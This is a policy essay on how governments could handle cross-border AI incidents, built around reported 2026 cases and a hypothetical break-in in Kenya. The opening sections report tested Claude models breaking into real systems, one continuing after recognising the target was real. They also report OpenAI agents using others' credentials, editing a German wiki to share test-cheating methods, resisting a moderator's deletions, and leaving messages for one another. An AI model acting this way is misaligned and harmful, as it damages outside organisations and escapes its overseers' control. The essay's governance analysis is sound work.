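Anthropic responded by checking 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left a connection open. One model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Anthropic blamed the faulty set-up more than the models, although one model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

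The company identified the break-ins on 24 July and tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July. The earliest break-in dated from April, but the two organisations it reached had noticed nothing and might never have found out otherwise.

The clearest cross-border case involved a German website. In September, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reported that OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a site for programmers, and used it to share ways of cheating on tests. When the moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups. Outside researchers discovered the activity in late August. OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks but had not announced it, and the company disputes that the tampering amounted to hacking. Reuters later reported traces of the agents' activity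 on other sites, including two belonging to Polish technology workers.

No single case has every feature of a cross-border break-in. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, and Anthropic did not say where the three organisations in its case were.

### How the European Commission responded

Foo reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that both companies told the European Commission about the break-ins before they told the public. Two days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI also filed a report on the German wiki, but the Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

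By October, the Commission's AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were not enough, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). It sent formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

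EU law may not have required the companies to report the incident. Under the AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside these rules. The Act exempts research and testing before release, the reporting duty applies to models on the market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible.

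The exemption does not cover testing in the real world, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody knows how it applies to a model that escapes a closed test. The Commission has a reasonable argument that a test is hardly internal once the agent is running code on another company's servers.

American law required even less. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face break-in arguably did not qualify, and that even if it had, the report would have needed little more than a date and a short summary. Two members of Congress asked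 OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said OpenAI refused to answer, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to investigate, but it set the terms. They had a few days on site, covered roughly one week of events, and did not examine a separate breach of OpenAI's own systems. Outside investigators who depend on a company's permission cannot easily insist on seeing more.

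### The same break-in in Kenya

Suppose an AI agent under test in California escapes next spring and breaks into a payments company in Nairobi. The developer notices a week later, when the Kenyan company is still unaware. Kenya is better placed than many countries because it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and belongs to the network of safety institutes. But its market is too small to let it set terms for a frontier developer.

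At the UN, nobody would receive a report, because governments left incident sharing out of the Global Dialogue. Kenya would have to learn of the incident from the developer, the victim or the press. It could then speak in the General Assembly or write to the Security Council, where the United States could veto any binding decision. The Scientific Panel could prepare a brief, as it did on OpenAI's agents, but it would have to rely on what the developer chose to publish. Kenya would get a large audience and possibly some useful advice, but not the developer's logs, and no UN body could order the developer to change its tests.

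The UN's AI Governance for Humanity Lab has proposed shared incident reporting and crisis protocols, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). If governments adopted such a system, the developer could notify a UN contact point, which would warn Kenya. This would help most when the victim hasn't noticed the incident. The OECD already has a public incident monitor, which lists the Hugging Face break-in with a machine-written summary (OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026)). The monitor is useful for counting incidents, but it relies on public reports, so it can't warn a victim about an incident that nobody has made public.

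Kenya could quote some promises from summit texts. In Seoul, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to be appropriately transparent with governments. In the November Paris declaration, they promised to be able to shut models down, but only in operations within their control, which may no longer include an agent that has copied its tools to a server in Nairobi. Kenya's officials could ask the American testing centre for help through the network of safety institutes. The centre could decline, and it may know only what the developer has told it.

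A new summit declaration could do better. The 20 governments that called for control of frontier models in September wanted shared reporting of serious incidents. Governments could agree on named contacts, a deadline and a form for reports in time for the Geneva summit in June 2027. A developer that ignored the declaration would risk only embarrassment, though that has some effect. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident the day after Reuters reported it, and promised a framework for disclosing such cases.

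Kenya could not use the Council of Europe's AI treaty. It is not in force, neither the United States nor Kenya has ratified it, and it exempts most research. The Council's cybercrime convention, which the United States has joined, helps police in member countries obtain evidence from abroad. But it mainly concerns intentional crimes, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at the developer intended the break-in. The Kenyan company might do better to sue for negligence in an American court, which could order the developer to hand over documents, though the lawsuit could take years.

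A new treaty could be modelled on the convention that governments adopted after Chernobyl. It might work like this:

1. The developer tells the US government within a day of finding that an agent has got out.
2. The US government warns Kenya as soon as it knows where the agent went, and passes on what the victim needs to close the hole.
3. Investigators from both countries examine the developer's logs and interview its staff.
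4. They publish their findings, without details that would help attackers.
5. The US government makes the developer fix the causes before it resumes similar tests.

Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones. Normally the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation and the country that built it takes part, so Kenya would lead this one. But unlike the wreckage of an aircraft, most of the evidence about an AI agent would be in another country, on the developer's computers in California. The treaty would have to give Kenyan investigators a right to see it, and the United States would have to agree to that in advance.

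| | UN today | Summit texts today | Incident treaty, if agreed | EU law today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States covered | All 193 members | Those that endorsed the text | Those that ratify; little use here without the United States | EU members, but it reaches foreign developers that sell there |
| Time to set up | 21 months from the Global Digital Compact to the first Dialogue | Under five months for Bletchley | Six months after Chernobyl; over seven years so far for the Council of Europe's AI treaty | Over five years from proposal to enforcement |
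| Duty to report | None | None to Kenya | Developer to its government, then government to Kenya | To the AI Office, but disputed for unreleased models |
| Access to evidence | Whatever is public | Whatever the developer shares | Logs and staff, if negotiators include them | Documents and access to models |
| Consequence of refusal | Criticism | Embarrassment | Whatever members agree, such as losing access to others' warnings | Fines of up to 3% of yearly sales |

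EU law is the strongest of these today, although Kenya had no part in writing it. The developer would not be exempt for being based in the United States, and it could be fined just for refusing a request for information, as The Next Web reported. However, the unit that enforces the rules had only 36 people when its powers took effect (The Next Web).

Kenya could benefit from these powers without waiting for a new treaty. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. They had the United States in mind, but Kenya could ask for such an agreement too. Kenya would still receive only what the Commission had obtained and was willing to share.

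### A "dialogue of dialogues"

One way to combine the routes is for the UN to connect existing groups without trying to replace them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called the Global Dialogue a "dialogue of dialogues" before it first met, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The organisers also used that phrase as the title of a closing plenary in Geneva.

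In Chatham House's account of a dialogue of dialogues, small coalitions of governments, companies and researchers would develop common standards on problems such as detecting deepfakes, which others could then adopt. The UN would help the coalitions find one another and make their results compatible. Chatham House compares this with the climate panel, the UN's aviation agency and the World Health Organization. The aviation comparison is too generous, because that agency's members have to follow its standards or give notice that they differ, while nobody would have to follow anything the dialogue produced.

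For the break-in in Kenya, linking the EU's AI Office, the safety institutes and the new channel between Washington and Beijing would help, because a warning that reached one of them could then reach Nairobi. The officials who run these bodies would have to agree, which is easier than getting 193 governments to agree. But they have reasons to refuse, since the AI Office has to protect confidential documents and the United States and China probably want to keep their channel to themselves.

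Chatham House concedes that the approach cannot bind either of those countries and warns that poorly managed coalitions could add to the fragmentation. It also notes that a new Secretary-General could neglect the Dialogue but not abolish it, because the General Assembly created it.

### Minimum viable interoperability by 2027

Costa Rica's proposal is more specific. Its minister, Paula Bogantes, told the Geneva session on safety that countries should adopt compatible terminology, risk classifications, documentation, incident reporting and methods for testing models in several languages before the 2027 Dialogue. According to the United Nations transcript, she called this "minimal viable interoperability" (most people now say "minimum"). Countries would recognize one another's tests, audits and certificates later. Chatham House supports the plan because the tasks are technical and governments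 can work on them even when they disagree politically.

The EU's code requires developers to report far more about an incident than the American state laws do. A developer must describe the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective action, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Regulators could agree on a common form fairly quickly by starting from the template the European Commission published in November 2025.

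They would also need to agree on what counts as an incident, which is harder. The German wiki suffered no measurable harm, so The Next Web could find no clear deadline for reporting it. A simple rule would be to report whenever an agent uses a computer system without permission. That would cover the wiki and all the break-ins of 2026, and nobody would first have to prove harm or deception. It would also produce many trivial reports, but developers could send the minor ones in batches, much like the periodic and combined reporting that Arnold and Llerena recommend.

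The regulators who already receive reports would have to agree first, and then the large developers would. Governments could then include the result in their common understandings for 2027. But Syed Ahmed of Infosys, whose company had tried to match different rules automatically, warned the same session that a shared vocabulary would not be enough. Someone has to compare the individual requirements under each term, and five months is a short time for that. The definition of an incident could also become political, because it determines which failures a company must admit.

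Bogantes also wanted AI agents to have verifiable identities and revocable permissions. Verifiable identities would help Kenya find out whose agent had broken in, but only if the agent used its own identity. OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials at Hugging Face. About half the accounts on the German wiki had names that pointed to OpenAI, which helped the researchers, but that may not happen again.

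### The New York University roadmap

Camelli and de Mooij, of the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, proposed a single framework with six annexes, which governments would develop over the first two Global Dialogues:

- common tests for frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure
- a declaration on AI and the integrity of information
- access to computing power, data and skills
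- guidelines for governments' own use of AI
- a mechanism for making national rules compatible
- options for coordinating the institutions that work on AI

The first and fifth annexes would help Kenya most. Common disclosure thresholds could determine when the developer has to report the incident, and compatible documents would let Kenyan officials use a report written for the EU. The other annexes would attract governments that care more about development than about frontier safety. Camelli and de Mooij argue that work on climate, migration and health advanced only when governments combined scattered initiatives into one agreement with annexes.

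All UN members would have to agree, or at least not object, and they would need somewhere other than the Dialogue to negotiate. They could begin the work in 2027, during the consultations on common understandings, and decide at the review of the Global Digital Compact whether to continue it.

The roadmap could easily fail if its six annexes had to pass together. The annex on information would cover elections and the duties of online platforms, which raise questions of free speech that governments disagree about. That dispute could hold up the common tests, just as the dispute over sharing pathogens has held up the whole Pandemic Agreement. Governments should be able to adopt each annex when it is ready. Some would then accept the annex on computing power and ignore the one on tests, but the tests would at least exist for governments that wanted them.

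### A small group first, or a framework treaty

A small group of countries could move faster. Its members would agree on a reporting deadline and on access to evidence, write both into their national laws, and admit any country that accepted the same terms. The governments behind September's call or the Paris declaration could start such a group. Chatham House thinks Britain could rally countries other than the two leading powers, because it has a strong safety research base and talks to both Washington and Beijing.

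If the United States stayed out, the group could still reach the Californian developer by making incident reports a condition of selling in its markets. Together, the EU, Britain and Japan are too large a market for most developers to give up. The plan would fail if members were afraid to enforce that condition. President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs in July after it fined Google under a different law, according to The Next Web. The group could also end up protecting only its own members. To avoid this, it should promise to warn any country that an agent has broken into, whether or not that country has joined. This would take little effort and would protect the Kenyan company from the start.

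A framework treaty would begin with general duties and leave specific ones to later protocols, as the ozone negotiators did. The states that negotiated the framework would have to ratify it first. But governments may sign the framework and never write the protocols. A framework without a protocol on incidents would be of little use in responding to the break-in in Kenya.

Once the Council of Europe's treaty is in force, members could add such a protocol to it and use the protocol to close the gap for research and testing. But Kenya would still need an invitation from every party to join the treaty. It would be simpler to negotiate a separate agreement on incidents first and leave the framework for later. Governments agreed to warn one another about nuclear accidents before they had a general treaty on nuclear safety.

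### One central institution or several linked ones?

The best argument for a single institution is that somebody would be responsible. In 2026 OpenAI's staff, Hugging Face, a wiki moderator and a group of outside researchers each saw part of what agents were doing, but none had the job of combining what they saw. One body that received every report might have noticed that agents in separate tests were leaving messages for one another. A single body would also suit poorer governments, which can't afford to send experts to a dozen forums. Officials in Nairobi would know whom to call if an agent broke into a Kenyan company.

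One objection is that a central institution would know only what developers and their governments told it. The United States objects even to a UN panel that writes reports, so it is unlikely to let a UN agency read an American company's logs. The agency might also spend years acquiring staff and powers, as the IAEA did, while AI agents became more capable.

The strongest argument for linked institutions is that they can start with whoever is willing, and the rest can continue if one fails. The Commission's response supports this argument because the EU could demand answers from American companies without first persuading Washington or the UN. Kerry and colleagues made a similar case for overlapping forums before these incidents happened.

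Linked institutions can leave an affected country without a warning. The AI Office might know about the Kenyan break-in but be unable to share the details, while the American testing centre assumes that the developer has already told the Kenyan authorities. A developer could also report to whichever regulator asks the fewest questions. The institutions would therefore need a firm rule about who passes on a warning, and how soon.

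Governments could centralise the warnings and leave investigations to several bodies. National regulators, safety institutes and the EU would each use the powers they already have, and all would send a short notice to one shared desk. An observatory, one of the models in Camelli and de Mooij's sixth annex, could grow into this desk. It would not need inspectors or the power to punish, so governments would have less reason to resist it. It would need very good security, because early reports may describe unfixed software flaws. The notice should therefore include who is affected and how to reach the developer, while the technical details go directly to the victim.
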